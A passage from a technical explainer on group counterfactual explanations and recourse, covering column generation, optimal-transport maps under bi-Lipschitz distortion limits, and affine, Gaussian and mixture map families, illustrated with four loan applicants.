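Valero-Leal and colleagues give the same argument for any pair of people. They put one counterfactual at the origin and the other at a permitted distance r from it, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. Averaging the two solutions puts both counterfactuals at the origin. Their proof ignores whether the model accepts these points. The difficulty remains when it does, as in the example of P and S, where all the points in both solutions lie on the lender's boundary.

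Without convexity, a solver may stop at a suboptimal solution or may fail to converge, which sometimes happened in Valero-Leal and colleagues' experiments. The advice can also become arbitrary: in the first solution, P is told to add more to income than to savings, and S the reverse, but nothing in their data justifies the difference, and the mirror image would be just as good. A constraint meant to keep the group's shape can therefore bring back some of the inconsistency that group explanations were supposed to remove.

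### The fewest counterfactuals that cover everyone

Sometimes a stakeholder wants people to share counterfactuals, because a short list is easier to read. *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation* (Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe, 2024) develops the one-for-many rule for this purpose by minimising the number of counterfactuals, whereas Carrizosa and colleagues fix that number and minimise distance. Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe also require everyone who shares a counterfactual to reach it by changing the same small set of features, and the user sets the maximum size of that set.

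If the applicants may change both income and savings, one counterfactual at (2, 2) covers all four. If each counterfactual may change only one feature, they need three. R and S can share (4, 0) by raising only their income, but P and Q need one each. The objective does not include distance, so when both features may change, (3, 3) is as good as (2, 2), even though it requires a larger change from everyone.

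The list of possible counterfactuals is far too long to search in full, so Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe use column generation, which builds up a short list as it goes:

1. Start with one counterfactual per person.
2. Find the smallest selection from the list that covers everyone, temporarily allowing fractions of a counterfactual. This also gives each person a weight, which measures how much the need to cover them adds to the total.
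3. Search for a new counterfactual that the model accepts and that covers people with a combined weight above 1. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, solve the selection problem again without fractions.

Each applicant starts with a weight of 1. A counterfactual at (4, 0) covers R and S, whose combined weight is 2, so the search adds it to the list. When the search stops, rounding up the fractional total gives a lower limit on the number of counterfactuals needed. If the final selection matches that limit, it is optimal. This happened in 94.1% of the runs that finished within the one-hour time limit.

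Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe compared column generation with a direct mixed-integer formulation adapted from Carrizosa and colleagues. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants, they explained 100 people under logistic regression, allowing at most two of the five features to change. Column generation explained them with 9 counterfactuals in about 12 minutes, while the direct formulation still had 16 when it reached the time limit. When three features could change, the direct formulation used one fewer counterfactual than column generation. The preprint describes the method as suitable for any black-box classifier, but the *INFORMS Journal on Optimization* version limits it to models that can be written as mixed-integer programs, such as neural networks with piecewise linear units.

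The minimum length of the list depends on the data and on how many features may change. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the method used 90 counterfactuals for 100 people when at most five features could change, and 11 when up to 15 could. Both runs reached the time limit, so shorter lists may exist. But a list of 90 hardly summarises a group of 100, and the list of 11 allows up to three quarters of each person's features to change.

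## Learning one transport map for the group

The joint methods produce a list of counterfactuals. Valero-Leal and colleagues instead look for a function that takes a member's data and returns that member's counterfactual. They call this function a functional group counterfactual. If it is simple enough, a user can read it, apply it to people who join the group later, and limit how much it distorts the group.

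### The functional definition

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the members' data, ŝ(x, c′) the model's score for the target class c′ at the point x, and α the score needed. Valero-Leal and colleagues look for the function g that solves

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖²

subject to ŝ(g(xᵢ), c′) > α for every member i, and

(1/k) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ ≤ K ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair i, j

where K and k are at least 1. The objective is the transport cost, and the last line is the bi-Lipschitz constraint from the joint problem, now applied to g.

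In their experiments, the model has to give the target class a probability above 0.8, so the counterfactuals lie some way beyond the usual boundary at 0.5. With logistic regression the new boundary is still straight, because a threshold on an increasing, invertible function of a linear score is equivalent to a threshold on the score itself (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*). Here the score has to exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A region defined by ">" has no nearest point, because one can always get slightly closer to its edge, so Otto and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting the edge as part of the region.

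Both conditions apply only to the n members, so the definition doesn't constrain where g sends newcomers. For any list of counterfactuals, some function maps each member to their counterfactual and takes arbitrary values elsewhere. If g can be any function, finding it is therefore equivalent to solving the joint problem, with the same n × d unknowns. The benefits come from restricting g to a small family, such as the affine maps g(x) = Ax + b. A general affine map has d² + d parameters, which is 110 for ten features, compared with 2,000 unknowns for a joint solution with 200 people. The affine map has fewer parameters than the joint solution only if the group has more than d + 1 members.

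### A destination that the optimisation chooses

The target distribution is chosen during the optimisation, rather than fixed in advance as in textbook optimal transport. It can be any distribution in which the model accepts every point.

Valero-Leal and colleagues make this explicit in a probabilistic version of their definition, intended for cases where a function is not enough. P is the distribution of the group, and the problem is to

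minimise ∫ c(x, x′) dπ(x, x′) over all distributions Q and all transport plans π from P to Q

subject to the same score condition on every destination x′. Here c is the cost of moving from x to x′.

When Q is free, splitting a point's weight among several destinations does not lower the transport cost. Any weight that leaves x must travel at least as far as the nearest accepted point, so the transport cost of any plan is at least the mean squared distance from the group to the accepted region. The nearest-point rule achieves this minimum. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) proves the result for any closed region. The paper is about causal models, but the theorem does not depend on that setting. *Stochastic Wasserstein Gradient Flows using Streaming Data* (Lanzetti, Balta and colleagues, 2023) had already proved it for closed convex regions, where the closest distribution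 is also unique. It describes the solution as projecting every particle of the distribution onto the region.

A plan can still split a person's weight if there is a tie. If the lender accepted anyone whose income or savings alone reached 4, an applicant at (1, 1) could go to (4, 1) or (1, 4), each at a squared distance of 9. Sending half the weight to each would give the same average squared distance.

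The probabilistic definition includes the score condition but not the bi-Lipschitz constraint, so its solution for the original lender is the independent solution, in which P and S still collide.

### Is the solution an optimal transport map?

Valero-Leal and colleagues state that the functional definition yields a Monge map (an optimal transport map), because minimising the distances between members and their counterfactuals is equivalent to minimising W2. This is correct without the bi-Lipschitz constraint. Suppose g had the lowest cost, but the members could lower the total by exchanging destinations. The model accepts each of those destinations regardless of which member moves there, so the exchange would be a permitted solution with a lower cost than g, contradicting the assumption that g had the lowest.

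The bi-Lipschitz constraint undermines this argument, because it depends on who goes where. Suppose K = k = 1, so that all distances must stay the same. The four applicants can then only move as a rigid shape, which may also turn or flip over. The shared shift by (2, 2) is one such move, with a mean cost of 8. The cheapest one flips the group:

g(x1, x2) = (3 − x2, 3 − x1)

This sends P, Q and R to their nearest accepted points and S to (3, 3), at a mean cost of 6. These destinations are the four openings from the earlier example, and the optimal assignment to them has a mean cost of 5. That assignment sends S to (2, 2) and P to (3, 3), but the constraint forbids this because it would put P and Q a distance of 2 apart instead of 1.41. The solution of the functional problem is therefore not an optimal transport map. It is also strange advice, since S starts with the lowest total and has to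 end up with the highest.

The constraint does not always have this effect. In the joint solution with K = k = 2, P and S ended up on either side of (2, 2). Swapping their destinations would leave the total unchanged, and no other exchange would lower it. Conditions on the destination distribution as a whole, such as a limit on the number of people in one region, do not have this effect either, because exchanging destinations leaves that distribution unchanged.

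Affine maps are optimal between the group and its image if the matrix A is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that v · Av is never negative for any vector v. In that case Ax + b is the gradient of the convex function ½ x · Ax + b · x, the form that Brenier's theorem requires. For a finite group there is also a direct proof. Let σ be any reassignment, so that member i goes where member σ(i) would have gone. The total cost changes by

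Σ ‖xᵢ − g(x_σ(i))‖² − Σ ‖xᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖² = Σ (xᵢ − x_σ(i)) · A (xᵢ − x_σ(i))

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so no reassignment lowers the cost. The flip's matrix is also symmetric, but it is not positive semidefinite because it turns the vector (1, 1) into (−1, −1).

Valero-Leal and colleagues use this restriction for a different reason, to make the bi-Lipschitz constraint convex. It also excludes flips, which is arguably just as useful for recourse. But it can raise the cost. With K = k = 1, it allows only the shared shift, so the applicants' mean cost rises from 6 to 8.

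A map that contains a rotation need not be optimal. For example, suppose four people stand at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a quarter turn moves each of them to the next person's place. Each person moves a squared distance of 2, although the same four places would be filled if everyone stayed put. Swapping the destinations of any two people leaves the total squared distance unchanged. The total falls only when three or more people exchange destinations in a cycle.

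Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 4* uses the matrix of this quarter turn to show why checking pairs is not enough. A matching minimizes total squared distance exactly when no cycle of exchanges, of any length, reduces that total. This property, called cyclical monotonicity, holds exactly when the matching is the gradient of some convex function, or one of its possible slopes where the function has a kink. A slight rotation may still give the best matching for a few people who are far apart, but not for a group spread continuously over an area.

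Optimality in this sense concerns only which applicant goes to which destination. The shared shift is an optimal transport map from the applicants to their destinations, but its transport cost is more than twice that of the independent solution.

### The independent solution is already one map

For a linear classifier, the independent solution is itself a single affine map. Write the score as w · x + β, and let α be the threshold on this score. Collecting the terms that contain x in the earlier formula for each person's nearest accepted point gives g(x) = Ax + b, with

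A = I − w wᵀ / ‖w‖² and b = ((α − β) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the projection onto the boundary. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) also derive it in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, for a boundary through the origin. For the lender, A has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and b is (2, 2). A is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so the projection is also an optimal transport map between the group and its image.

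The formula depends only on the boundary, so it needs no optimisation and no data about the group. It also works for every new applicant the lender refuses. The applicant with no income and a debt of 1, whom the lender still refused after the shared shift, moves from (0, −1) to (2.5, 1.5), which is on the boundary. The formula would move applicants the lender already accepts back to the boundary, but they need no recourse.

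This limits how much is new in the linear case, which includes the main experiments of Valero-Leal and colleagues. They count n × d parameters for the independent solution, although the boundary alone determines that solution.

One person's counterfactual is enough to work out everyone's. Suppose S learns that the nearest accepted point to (0, 0) is (2, 2). The direction of the move shows that income and savings count equally, and the end point lies on the boundary, so the rule must be x1 + x2 ≥ 4. Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual reveals an entire linear model under Euclidean or any other smooth distance. Under distances with corners, such as the sum of absolute changes, up to d + 1 counterfactuals are needed, which means up to 3 for the lender's model. They treat this as a security risk for the model's owner.

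The projection is also relevant to the complaint that point-by-point methods tailor recourse to noise in each person's data. Artelt and colleagues add independent random errors with variance 1 to each feature and show that the nearest counterfactual moves by an average squared distance of d − 1. The errors have an average squared length of d, and the projection removes them in only one direction. The recommended change, g(x) − x, is affected only by the part removed, which has an average squared size of 1. With ten features, the errors therefore move the destination by an average squared distance of 9 and alter the recommended change by 1. Under a shared shift, the recommended change stays fixed and the destination moves by the full 10. A map that preserves the distances between people also preserves the errors in their data, so the complaint about noise is valid only if it concerns the recommended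 change.

The result depends on a straight boundary and on features that people can change freely. Suppose nobody's savings could go above 2.5. The nearest accepted point for Q would then be (1.5, 2.5), while those for P and R would stay the same. P starts halfway between Q and R, so an affine map that moved Q and R to their nearest accepted points would have to move P to the midpoint of those points, (2.25, 1.75). But the nearest accepted point to P is (2, 2), so no affine map gives the independent solution.

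For tree ensembles, the nearest-box rule of *Counterfactual Maps* is still a function defined everywhere, but it is not affine. It divides the feature space into cells, one for each box of the target class. The advice can change abruptly at the border between two cells, so this map may violate both the upper limit K and the lower limit.

### Protection against collapse

For a linear classifier with freely changeable features, then, the constrained map mainly adds protection against collapse. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. An affine map satisfies the bi-Lipschitz constraint for all possible pairs if its largest singular value is at most K and its smallest is at least 1/k. The projection's singular values are 1 in every direction along the boundary and 0 in the direction across it, so it fails this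 test however large k is.

A limit on the singular values of A covers future applicants as well as current members, so it is stronger than checking only the members. If the group consisted of Q, R and S, the independent solution would shrink no distance between them by more than a factor of 1.41, so it would satisfy the constraint with k = 1.5. But if P then applied, P would land on the same point as S.

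Among the symmetric positive semidefinite maps that meet this limit, the one with the lowest mean cost for the four applicants preserves distances along the boundary and shrinks distances across it by a factor of k. It always sends S to (2, 2) and sends the others past the boundary. The mean cost is 2 + 1.5 (1 + 1/k)².

| Limit on shrinking, k | Mean squared cost | Distance between P and S after the move |
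|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shared shift) | 8 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 6.17 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4.16 | 0.28 |
| No limit (the independent solution) | 3.5 | 0 |

With k = 2, the joint method kept P and S equally far apart at a mean cost of only 3.56, by moving them sideways in opposite directions. The affine map cannot do this without also moving Q and R, but it avoids the arbitrary choice of which of the two goes which way, and it gives the same advice to everyone with the same total. The whole extra cost comes from P, Q and R, because the cost for S is 8 in every row of the table.

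### Shape, volume and density

The bi-Lipschitz constraint also limits how densely people can end up packed together. A finite group has no density, so the argument concerns a wider population from which its members come. Let p be the density of this population before the move and q the density afterwards. A small region around x must contain the same total weight after the move as before, so

p(x) = q(g(x)) · |det Dg(x)|

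Dg(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the slopes of g at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g multiplies small volumes there. If g is differentiable and satisfies the constraint everywhere, all d singular values of Dg(x) lie between 1/k and K. The absolute determinant is their product, so it lies between 1/kᵈ and Kᵈ. Dividing by it gives the result of Valero-Leal and colleagues:

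p(x) / Kᵈ ≤ q(g(x)) ≤ kᵈ p(x)

If K = k = 1, both limits equal p(x), so the density stays the same. Valero-Leal and colleagues connect the constraint to two properties, isotropy and volume preservation. An isotropic map changes all distances by the same factor, while a volume-preserving map has an absolute determinant of 1 everywhere. Each property can hold without the other. In two dimensions, halving all distances is isotropic but makes the density four times as high. Doubling one feature and halving the other leaves volumes and densities unchanged but deforms the group. A map with both properties preserves every distance.

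The upper limit, kᵈ, is the one that matters for crowding, and it loosens quickly as the number of features grows:

| Features | Highest possible increase in density, k = 1.01 | Highest possible increase in density, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 10 | 1.10-fold | about 58-fold |
| 50 | 1.64-fold | about 640 million-fold |

Valero-Leal and colleagues test both values of k on datasets with between 5 and 54 features. For the larger datasets, even a moderate k of 1.5 gives almost no guarantee about density. To guarantee that density at most doubles, k would have to be at most about 1.07 with ten features and 1.014 with fifty.

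These worst cases occur only if the map shrinks distances by the full factor of k in every direction. A map that compresses the group only across the boundary, like the ones for the four applicants, increases density by a factor of k regardless of the number of features. For an affine map, the bound is unnecessary because the determinant of A is the same everywhere and gives the exact change in density. If A is symmetric and positive definite, requiring a minimum determinant is a convex constraint, so a user who cares mainly about density could limit its increase directly.

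Even a map that preserves density exactly can send people to places that are too crowded. A tightly packed group stays just as tightly packed, and the problem does not include the number of houses or loans available at the destination.

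## Affine, Gaussian and mixture maps

Valero-Leal and colleagues build all their families of maps from affine maps g(x) = Ax + b, and the families differ mainly in which matrices A they allow. A smaller family has fewer unknowns and is easier to optimise. But its lowest transport cost for a group can never be below that of a larger family that contains it, because the larger family includes all the same maps.

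The table assumes a linear classifier and a limit on distortion. For comparison, finding a separate counterfactual for each of 200 people with ten features means solving for 2,000 unknowns.

| Family | Allowed matrices A | Unknowns | With ten features | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General affine | Any | d² + d | 110 | Not convex |
| Semidefinite affine | Symmetric positive semidefinite | d(d + 1)/2 + d | 65 | Semidefinite program |
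| Diagonal affine | Diagonal, with positive entries | 2d | 20 | Quadratic program |
| Full Gaussian | Symmetric positive semidefinite | d(d + 1) + d | 120 | Semidefinite program |
| Commuting Gaussian | Stretches along the group's own axes | 2d | 20 | Quadratic program |
| Scaled Gaussian | Multiples of the identity matrix I | d + 1 | 11 | Quadratic program |
| Gaussian mixture with m components | One semidefinite matrix per component | m (d(d + 1) + d) | 360 for m = 3 | Semidefinite program |

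With ten features, the semidefinite map has fewer unknowns than separate points if the group has at least seven members. A three-component mixture has fewer only if the group has at least 37. The number of features matters more than the size of the group. With 54 features, the semidefinite map has 1,539 unknowns, the diagonal map has 108 and the scaled Gaussian has 55.

### General affine maps

Without a limit on distortion, finding the best affine map is a convex quadratic program, which means minimizing a bowl-shaped quadratic function under linear constraints.

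The problem has this form because the members' data are known numbers. Applicant Q starts at (0, 2), so Q's income after the move is 0 × a₁₁ + 2 × a₁₂ + b₁, which is linear in the unknown entries of A and b. The same is true of every feature of every member. The transport cost is a sum of squares of such expressions, so it is a convex quadratic (bowl-shaped) function of those entries. With a linear classifier, the score condition adds one linear inequality per member.

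The convex objective can have more than one minimizer. This happens when the group has no spread in some direction, which is unavoidable with d members or fewer, where d is the number of features. Several affine maps then move the current members identically but would move new members differently.

For the four applicants, the quadratic program gives the projection onto the boundary, so P and S are mapped to the same point. As in the joint problem, adding an upper limit on stretching does not prevent this, but the problem stays convex. Because the limit is quadratic in A, adding it gives a quadratically constrained quadratic program, in which some constraints have curved boundaries.

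The lower limit again makes the problem non-convex. Valero-Leal and colleagues show this with two matrices that preserve all distances. One is the identity matrix, which leaves everyone in place, and the other reverses the sign of the second feature:

A₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and A₂ = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

Their average is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which sets the second feature to zero. It maps two people who differ only in that feature to the same point, so it violates the lower limit for any k.

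Reversals can also be cheap, so a solver may well choose one. With K = k = 2, a general matrix allows the following map for the four applicants:

A = [[0.25, −0.75], [−0.75, 0.25]] and b = (2.5, 2.5)

The map sends P, Q and R to their nearest accepted points at a cost of 2 each, and S to (2.5, 2.5) at a cost of 12.5. The mean cost is 4.625, but the map takes S from the lowest total to the highest, as the earlier flip with K = k = 1 did.

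### Bounding the eigenvalues

Valero-Leal and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring A to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes without reversing any of them. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues, which equal its singular values. The bi-Lipschitz constraint therefore holds exactly when all the eigenvalues lie between 1/k and K.

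This condition is convex because one can write it without mentioning eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix, the smallest and largest eigenvalues are the smallest and largest values that v · Av takes over all vectors v of length 1. The condition is therefore

1/k ≤ v · Av ≤ K for every v of length 1

For any fixed v, the middle expression, v · Av, is linear in the entries of A, so if two matrices satisfy the inequalities, their average does too. The inequalities are usually written (1/k) I ⪯ A ⪯ K I, where X ⪯ Y means that Y − X is positive semidefinite.

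For a general matrix, the lower limit applies to the length ‖Av‖, and averaging can reduce that length to zero. When v = (0, 1), ‖A₂v‖ is 1, which satisfies the limit, but v · A₂v is −1, which the semidefinite condition forbids.

A problem with this kind of condition is a semidefinite program. Its constraints require some matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, which amounts to infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each direction v. Together they enclose a region with curved walls that is still convex. With two features and k = 2, the lower limit comes down to three inequalities:

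a₁₁ ≥ ½, a₂₂ ≥ ½ and (a₁₁ − ½)(a₂₂ − ½) ≥ a₁₂²

Standard solvers can handle such constraints. For a group of 200, the two matrix conditions also replace 19,900 conditions on pairs of members.

The convexity does not require the map to be affine. *Regularity as Regularization* (2019) defines two properties of convex functions that correspond to the two limits. A function f is K-smooth if its gradient stretches distances at most K-fold, and (1/k)-strongly convex if f(x) − ‖x‖²/(2k) is convex. The average of two functions with both properties also has both. One could therefore put the same limits on more flexible maps that are gradients of convex functions.

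The restriction excludes reversals and rotations, and it also forces cross-effects to be equal, because A must be symmetric. If each extra unit of income lowers an applicant's recommended savings by a quarter of a unit, each extra unit of savings must lower the recommended income by the same amount. There is no particular reason to expect this symmetry in lending, and rescaling one of the features can change whether it holds.

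### Diagonal maps and the four applicants

With a diagonal matrix, each feature gets its own stretching factor aⱼ and shift bⱼ, so the recommended income, for example, depends only on current income. The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries aⱼ, so the distortion limit becomes 1/k ≤ aⱼ ≤ K for each feature. Because these inequalities are linear, the problem is again a quadratic program.

With K = k = 2, the best semidefinite and diagonal maps for the four applicants are

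semidefinite: A = [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]], b = (2, 2)

diagonal: A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], b = (2, 2)

| Applicant | Start | Semidefinite map | Squared cost | Diagonal map | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 4.5 |
| Q | (0, 2) | (1.5, 3.5) | 4.5 | (2, 3) | 5 |
| R | (2, 0) | (3.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | (3, 2) | 5 |
| S | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 8 | (2, 2) | 8 |
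| Mean | | | 5.375 | | 5.625 |

The semidefinite matrix has eigenvalue ½ across the boundary, in the direction (1, 1), and eigenvalue 1 along it, in the direction (1, −1). The map raises each of an applicant's two features by 2 minus a quarter of their current total.

Those two directions both involve income and savings equally, so the diagonal map cannot compress the group across the boundary without compressing it as much along the boundary. It reduces the distance between Q and R from 2.83 to 1.41, whereas the semidefinite map leaves that distance unchanged. The semidefinite map has determinant ½, so it doubles the density of the population that the applicants come from, while the diagonal map has determinant ¼ and quadruples it.

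The difference grows as the limit on compression loosens. The semidefinite map approaches the projection, which has a mean cost of 3.5 and sends only P and S to the same point. The diagonal map approaches A = 0, which sends all four applicants to (2, 2) at a mean cost of 4.5. A loose limit is therefore riskier with a diagonal map, at least when the boundary runs diagonally to the feature axes.

Both maps apply to newcomers, but neither guarantees acceptance. An applicant at (−1, 0) has no savings and a loss of 1 instead of an income. The semidefinite map sends this person to (1.25, 2.25), and the diagonal map sends them to (1.5, 2). Both points have a total of 3.5, and the lender still refuses. Under either map, an applicant with total t ends up with a total of 4 + t/2, so the lender refuses anyone whose original total is below zero.

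### Treating the group as a Gaussian

Another approach describes the group by a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, instead of a list of members. A Gaussian has a mean m, which gives its centre, and a covariance matrix C, which gives its spread in every direction. The group has mean m₀ and covariance C₀ before the move, and unknown mean m₁ and covariance C₁ afterwards.

Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, derive the lowest cost of moving between two such distributions. Let x be a random starting point and y its destination. Expanding the mean squared distance gives

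E‖x − y‖² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr(C₀) + tr(C₁) − 2 tr(M)

where E is the average, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and M is the cross-covariance, which records how starting points vary together with destinations. Only M depends on who goes where, so the cheapest plan is the one that makes tr(M) as large as possible.

With a single feature, the limit on M is familiar. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, so the lowest cost is

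(m₀ − m₁)² + σ₀² + σ₁² − 2σ₀σ₁ = (m₀ − m₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)²

One pays for moving the centre and for changing the spread.

With several features, the corresponding limit is that the joint covariance matrix of x and y, [[C₀, M], [Mᵀ, C₁]], must be positive semidefinite. As Bhatia and colleagues explain, this means that M = √C₀ Z √C₁ for some matrix Z that never lengthens a vector. Here √C is the positive semidefinite matrix whose square is C. The largest possible tr(M) is then the sum of the singular values of √C₁ √C₀, which equals the trace of √(√C₀ C₁ √C₀). Substituting this gives the squared Wasserstein distance:

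W2² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr(C₀) + tr(C₁) − 2 tr √(√C₀ C₁ √C₀)

If C₀ is invertible, an affine map achieves this cost, with

A = (√C₀)⁻¹ √(√C₀ C₁ √C₀) (√C₀)⁻¹ and b = m₁ − A m₀

This A is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Multiplying out A C₀ A gives C₁, which confirms that the map produces the intended spread.

The formula is awkward to optimise because the unknown C₁ sits inside nested square roots. Valero-Leal and colleagues remove the roots by making A an additional unknown. Under the map, the cross-covariance is M = C₀A, so the problem becomes

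minimise ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr(C₁) − 2 tr(A C₀)

subject to [[C₀, C₀A], [AC₀, C₁]] being positive semidefinite

together with the score condition and the limits on A. The constant tr(C₀) drops out. The block matrix is linear in A and C₁, so this is a semidefinite program.

The block condition holds exactly when C₁ − A C₀ A is positive semidefinite, so C₁ can be larger than A C₀ A, the spread the map produces, but never smaller. Minimising the objective, which includes tr(C₁), makes the two equal, so the inequality gives the same answer as an equality would.

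The count in the table is high because the solver has to find C₁ as well as A. With ten features, the finished map contains only 65 numbers, the same as the semidefinite affine map.

In fact, the two families pose the same problem. Replacing C₁ by A C₀ A turns the Gaussian cost into

‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr((A − I) C₀ (A − I))

which is the mean squared distance under an affine map for any group with mean m₀ and covariance C₀, whether or not it looks like a bell curve. The four applicants illustrate this. Their mean is (0.75, 0.75), and their variance is 0.375 across the boundary and 1 along it. The semidefinite map with k = 2 moves the mean to (2.375, 2.375), which costs 5.281, and halves the spread across the boundary, which costs ¼ × 0.375, or 0.094. The total is 5.375, as before.

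Valero-Leal and colleagues apply the score condition only to the group's actual members. The Gaussian assumption would matter if the condition applied to the whole distribution, but no invertible affine map could then put all of it on one side of a straight boundary, because a Gaussian extends indefinitely in every direction. If they also compute the covariance from the members, dividing by n, the full Gaussian and semidefinite affine families have the same solutions. The work of evaluating the closed formula doesn't depend on the group's size, but the formula also works for the affine map, and the solver still has to check every member's score.

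### Commuting and scaled Gaussians

The matrix square roots simplify if C₀ and C₁ commute, meaning that C₀C₁ = C₁C₀. The group then keeps its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which its members vary independently, and only the spread along each axis can change. Let λⱼ be the variance along axis j before the move and sⱼ the standard deviation afterwards. On each axis the one-feature formula applies, so the cost is

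‖m₀ − m₁‖² + Σ (√λⱼ − sⱼ)²

The map has to turn a standard deviation of √λⱼ into sⱼ, so it stretches axis j by

aⱼ = sⱼ / √λⱼ

The variance after the move is then aⱼ² λⱼ = sⱼ², as required. In the main text of Valero-Leal and colleagues, the square root covers the whole fraction sⱼ/λⱼ, which would give a variance of sⱼ. Their proof has the correct formula.

The unknowns are the d coordinates of m₁ and the d values sⱼ, so ten features give 20 unknowns. Valero-Leal and colleagues classify the problem as a quadratically constrained quadratic program. But the stretching factors, the distortion limits and, for a linear classifier, the score condition are all linear in sⱼ, so an ordinary quadratic program is enough.

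A commuting Gaussian map is in effect a diagonal map along the group's principal axes instead of the feature axes. Which works better depends on the direction of the boundary. The four applicants vary most along the lender's boundary and least across it, so the best semidefinite map is a commuting one, with a mean cost of 5.375. If the lender ignored savings and required an income of 4, the diagonal map would match the semidefinite one at a mean cost of 13.31 with k = 2, while the best commuting map would have a mean cost of 13.48. When the features are uncorrelated within the group, the two sets of axes coincide.

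The scaled Gaussian goes further and requires C₁ = h C₀ for a single positive number h. The map is then A = √h I, which shrinks or enlarges the group equally in every direction and keeps its shape. Its cost is

‖m₀ − m₁‖² + (√h − 1)² tr(C₀)

Treating √h as an unknown makes this a quadratic program with d + 1 unknowns, or 11 with ten features. The main text of Valero-Leal and colleagues has a plus sign between (√h − 1)² and the trace, but the derivation in their appendix gives the product of the two. The product is correct because resizing a widely spread group moves its members further than resizing a compact one.

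For the four applicants with k = 2, the best choice is √h = ½. The mean again moves to (2.375, 2.375), which contributes 5.281 to the transport cost, and the resizing adds ¼ × 1.375, or 0.344. The total of 5.625 matches that of the diagonal map, which happens to use the same factor for both features. The scaled Gaussian would do worse wherever the best factors differed between features. Under the lender that looks only at income, it also has a transport cost of 13.48, because it has to compress savings that could have stayed unchanged.

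### Several maps for one group

All the maps so far apply one formula to everyone. A mixture map instead describes the group as a weighted combination of m Gaussians, called components, and gives each component its own affine map. Valero-Leal and colleagues propose this for groups with several distinct clusters. *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) notes that Gaussian mixtures can approximate any distribution with finite variance arbitrarily closely in Wasserstein distance, so they are flexible enough for almost any group.

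A group with several clusters may still need only one map. If the boundary is straight, the features can change freely and there is no limit on distortion, the projection gets any group accepted with the least total change. Several maps help when the boundary bends. For example, if the lender accepted anyone whose income or savings alone reached 4, one component could move towards higher income and another towards higher savings.

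The method sends the j-th component of the original group to the j-th component of the counterfactual group and keeps the weights wⱼ unchanged. The cost is the weighted sum of the Gaussian costs:

w₁ W2²(component 1) + … + w_m W2²(component m)

Valero-Leal and colleagues present this as an approximation to the squared Wasserstein distance between the two mixtures. It never underestimates that distance, because moving component to component is one possible transport plan and a better one may exist. *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* describes a less restrictive version, which also chooses how to pair the components, and finds that even this usually gives a larger value than the true optimum. The advantage of both versions is that they reduce the problem to a small table of squared distances between components.

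A mixture also complicates the advice for someone who lies between two clusters, because they belong partly to both components. Their recourse may then depend on a random draw, or on a cut-off where the advice changes abruptly.

Distortion is also harder to control, because two people may follow different maps. Valero-Leal and colleagues therefore require each matrix Aⱼ to satisfy the eigenvalue limits and the expected distance between any two people's destinations to stay within the usual bounds. They treat the second requirement as equivalent to a limit on the averaged map, whose matrix is w₁A₁ + … + w_mA_m. The two are not equivalent, because the averaged map gives the distance between two people's average destinations, which can be shorter than the average distance between their destinations.

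The limits on the individual and averaged maps do not prevent collapse. Suppose one component covers people like P, Q and R, and the other covers people like S. The lowest-cost maps are shifts of (1, 1) for the first component and (2, 2) for the second, with the same mean cost as the independent solution, 3.5. Both matrices are I, and so is their weighted average, so the limits hold even with K = k = 1, but the maps still send both P and S to (2, 2). *Regularity as Regularization* defines a similar local version of its two properties. This version applies only to pairs of points in the same part of the space, so it also doesn't limit how close together points from different parts can end up.

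## Results of the learned maps on fifteen datasets

Valero-Leal and colleagues tested these families of maps on 15 datasets with only numerical features. The datasets come from the benchmark in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022). They have between 5 and 54 features and between 2,554 and 940,160 rows. Some concern people, such as the credit and bank marketing datasets, but others describe wines, forest cover or particle collisions, where recourse has no practical meaning.

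The model was always logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Grinsztajn and colleagues had found tree-based models the most accurate on this kind of data. Valero-Leal and colleagues accept that logistic regression will often predict less well, because they wanted to compare explanation methods for a given model, not to find the best model.

Clustering produced 300 groups, an average of 20 per dataset. Each group had to move to the opposite class with a predicted probability above 0.8. The two distortion limits were equal and took five values, K = k = 1.01, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5, which makes 1,500 combinations of group and limit. At 1.01, distances can change by only about 1%, so a semidefinite map is almost a shared shift. At 5, distances can shrink to a fifth of their original size.

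The three baselines were the independent solution, the joint method with an upper limit on stretching, and the joint method with both limits. The first two have the same solution here because the upper limit has no effect when the boundary is straight and the features can change freely, so the experiment has only two distinct baselines.

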